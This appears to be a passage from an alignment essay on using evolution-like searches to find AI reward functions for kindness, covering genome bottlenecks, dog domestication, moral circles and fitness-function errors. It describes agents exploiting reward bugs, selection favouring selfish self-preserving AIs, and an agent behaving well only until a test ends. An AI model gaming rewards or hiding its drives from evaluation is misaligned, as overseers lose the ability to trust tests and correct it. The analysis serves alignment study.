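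A search need not repeat everything evolution did. Evolution was changing bodies, diets and immune systems along with social drives, while a search can work on social drives alone. It can also start from human guesses, stop weak candidates early and use gradients. Byrnes himself imagines a future in which training a brain-like AI takes far less computation than most people expect, which would also reduce the computation needed for a search.

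Even a search that needed little compute would create many capable agents with bad drives, because it can test a drive only by letting agents learn from it. Testing drives on weaker agents would be safer, but Booth and colleagues found that a reward can be excellent for one learner and terrible for another. A drive that kept a weak agent kind might not keep a strong one kind.

Time was only one of evolution's advantages:

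| What evolution had | What a search could have |
|---|---|
| Billions of lifetimes, each lasting years | Far fewer or much shorter lifetimes, with better starting guesses |
| Climates, foods and diseases that kept changing | Worlds generated at random, within the limits of the generator |
| Predators, parasites and rivals that adapted in turn | Populations of agents that learn against each other |
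| A physical world with its own poisons and deceptions | Only the exploits that designers add or that come from bugs |
| A small genome | Any limit on size that the designer chooses |

Rivals are among the easier conditions to reproduce, as Capture the Flag showed on a small scale. They matter because they look for weaknesses in a drive. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, exploiting those birds' drive to feed the chicks there. Some of those birds have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble the host's. In a simulated world, a second group of agents could gain fitness by exploiting the first group's kindness. This would select against drives that are easy to abuse, and if abuse were common enough, it might also select against kindness.

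The physical world is much harder to reproduce. Human ancestors met poisonous plants, infected water and dishonest neighbours without anyone having to think of them in advance. In a simulation, somebody has to include each hazard or write rules that produce it. Metoyer's search never included the free reset that later ruined its reward. Simulators also have bugs, and a search may select drives that depend on them.

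The limit on the genome's size is the easiest of evolution's conditions for a search to copy. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* notes that spiders spin webs and whales swim soon after birth, yet the genome has room for only a small fraction of the information in the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store 6 billion bits. A human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 36 bits to identify which of 86 billion neurons each one leads to. A full wiring list would therefore need about 600,000 times as much space as the genome has.

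Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, conclude that the genome must carry rules for building circuits. They imitated this by compressing the connections of artificial neural networks into far smaller descriptions. Networks rebuilt from these descriptions could perform well before any further training, and on complex problems they also adapted better to new tasks. They suggest that this compression favours simple circuits that are useful in many situations.

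A designer could limit a reward function to a few thousand bits, much as the genome limits the information available to specify human drives, but a proxy such as "reward smiles" would still fit easily. Human drives evolved under that limit and still include proxies, such as a taste for sweetness.

### Would selection favour selfishness?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection among AIs would favour selfish ones, since systems that preserve themselves and gather resources tend to leave more copies. In a 2024 paper on the "selfish machine", the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that he treats all selection as alike. They compare people choosing which systems to keep to breeders of domestic animals, who can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

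A search for reward functions can work like breeding or like natural selection. It is a kind of breeding if it uses an explicit fitness function. If agents live or die in a shared world without being scored, selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and kindness spreads only under special conditions. Wang and colleagues obtained cooperation by choosing how to group their agents and by scoring whole groups.

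The domestication of dogs is perhaps the closest thing to a successful search for drives that suit humans. People who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee as family sometimes get badly hurt, which suggests that a loving upbringing can't supply drives the animal lacks. Dogs descend from wolves, but many generations of selection have made them far more attached to people. This took thousands of years, though, and began with a social animal. Dogs are also much less powerful than their breeders, who could observe their behaviour directly and get rid of any dogs that bit.

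### Kindness to whom?

Drives that evolve among simulated agents may make them kind only to one another. Suppose striped animals in a simulated forest evolve to find each other's distress calls painful, so they groom and feed any of their kind that calls. The drive responds to a high-pitched call from a striped animal. Humans have no stripes and have lower voices, so an AI with this drive might ignore them completely.

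Byrnes's own plan has an equivalent problem, which he calls getting the right "moral circle". He thinks the human brain has innate detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria, but they produce plenty of disagreement about flies. An AI would be indifferent to humans if its circle were too small, and might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it were too large.

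His remedy is to give the AI detectors for human faces and voices, which ordinary machine learning can already provide. After a search, a designer could replace the detector for striped animals with these and keep the rest of the drive. But nobody knows whether the rest would still work, since the search would have tuned it to the signals of simulated animals. Designers could instead put realistic humans in the simulation or let real people interact with the agents. But realistic simulated humans would be very hard to build, and real people are far too slow to interact with agents over billions of lifetimes.

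Detectors don't permanently solve the problem either. According to Byrnes, people constantly and unconsciously decide whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. An AI could likewise learn to ignore people whose suffering was unpleasant to think about.

An imbalance of power may be an even harder test. Human social drives evolved among people of roughly similar strength, who could catch and punish one another. Byrnes imagines a pessimist arguing that people are honest mainly because they could always be caught, so an AI far more powerful than humans would have no reason to be honest. An optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when nobody could find out, and that some leaders have stayed fairly humble through decades of power. Byrnes tentatively thinks kindness can survive a great imbalance of power, but only with the right kind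 of motivation.

A search can select for agents that treat others well when they have power over them, and can do so more directly than evolution did. Designers could give one agent overwhelming power over the others in some simulated lifetimes and include how the others fared in the fitness function. Such situations may have been too rare in human evolution to have had much influence. But the simulated agents would have power only over one another, so designers would have to infer how an AI would treat people from how these agents treated each other.

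### The fitness function still has to come from somewhere

People consider searching for social drives because they can't write a reward function for kindness. But to run the search, they have to write a fitness function for kindness, and any mistake in that function will affect every candidate the search selects.

Suppose the fitness function is the average happiness that simulated people report, from 0 to 10. Agents with one drive help people with their projects and score 7, while agents with another drive keep everyone on a pleasant drug and score 9, so the search selects the second drive. Byrnes fears a similar outcome from Sympathy Reward alone, which might lead a powerful AI to strap people to tables and give them heroin. Designers can add a penalty for drugs to the fitness function, but then they have to anticipate the next unwanted way to raise happiness scores.

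Even if births and deaths replace a score, the designer still chooses the food supply, how much energy actions use, and who meets whom. Kanagawa and Doya found that an appetite for food evolved only under some of these conditions, and kindness is likely to need more specific ones.

Moving the problem up a level makes it easier in some ways. A fitness function can score the long-term results of an agent's behaviour. People could judge a few finalists by watching them, as viewers did with running robots in Ma and colleagues' study. A simulation also records everything, so the outer loop can afterwards count even the lies that no other agent noticed, which a penalty during the agent's lifetime would miss.

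This last advantage depends on the agents not knowing about the record. A capable agent that suspected a test could behave well until the test ended and score as highly as a kind one. Cannell's sealed worlds are meant to prevent this by keeping agents ignorant of computers. An AI that does useful work in the real world would soon learn about computers, so the designers would be relying on drives they had tested only in agents with much less knowledge.

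A narrower search would depend less on the fitness function. Developers could follow Byrnes's plan for the structure of the social drives and use an outer loop only to set their strengths, the kind of tuning he finds plausible. He points out that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, while an extremely strong one would override everything else, so a useful setting should lie in between, though he doesn't know where. Singh and colleagues addressed a simple version of this question with their search, which showed that a penalty for thirst helped only in a narrow range.

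Tuning would also help fit human drives to a non-human learner. Byrnes warns that human drives work together with a human body, culture and speed of thought, and may produce different behaviour in an AI. An outer loop would test the drives with the AI's own learning algorithm and upbringing. The designers would still need a fitness function that favoured the right balance, but they would know what each number meant and could reject a setting that made no sense.

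### How robust are evolved drives?

The case for copying evolution assumes that the drives it produced are robust. People's behaviour in modern conditions gives reason to doubt this.

The taste for sugar is a mild example. Where sugar is cheap, this taste contributes to obesity and diabetes, but the effect on fitness may be limited because much of the harm comes after people have had their children.

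Contraception is a clearer failure in terms of fitness. Sexual desire led to offspring often enough that there was little selection pressure for a separate desire to have as many descendants as possible. Now that people can have sex without having children, many do, and in more than half of the world's countries the birth rate is too low to replace the population. Samuelson and Swinkels' model would predict this kind of failure when the link between a pleasure and reproduction breaks. Metoyer's agents similarly obtained their reward without doing the task, except that people who use contraception usually know that it prevents reproduction.

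Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without providing anything useful, but reward doesn't fully determine what people want. Byrnes points out that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the experience as good if they tried it, but they judge the plan by their learned values and reject it. Some people go further and change their own rewards. Someone addicted to alcohol may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. Most people would call this wise, but a designer might feel differently about an AI that changed its reward function because it had come to want something else.

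None of these examples refutes Cannell's claim that humans have been hugely successful by the standard of their genes. Population size is the right measure of that success, but it reflects farming and medicine as well as drives, and it measures past success under conditions that are changing quickly. It also doesn't measure kindness, since chickens outnumber people largely because people eat them.

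Contraception has greatly weakened the link between human drives and the spread of genes, but the traits that people value, such as love for their children, loyalty to friends and compassion for strangers, have held up better. People in large cities still care for their families, and many give money to help others they will never meet. The same drives have coexisted with slavery and war, but compassion has survived enormous changes in how people live.

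This is somewhat encouraging if designers already know which drive to install, because a drive can outlast the conditions that produced it. It is less encouraging if they use a search, because they would then be selecting for an outcome, as evolution does, rather than installing the drive directly. If they select for human welfare, an AI could end up just as lastingly attached to a proxy for it, such as smiling faces or calm voices.

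People also judge their drives by values that those drives helped to form. Most see nothing wrong with having fewer children than they could, so they don't consider contraception a malfunction. An AI whose drives were found by search might be equally content with a result that its designers regarded as a disaster.
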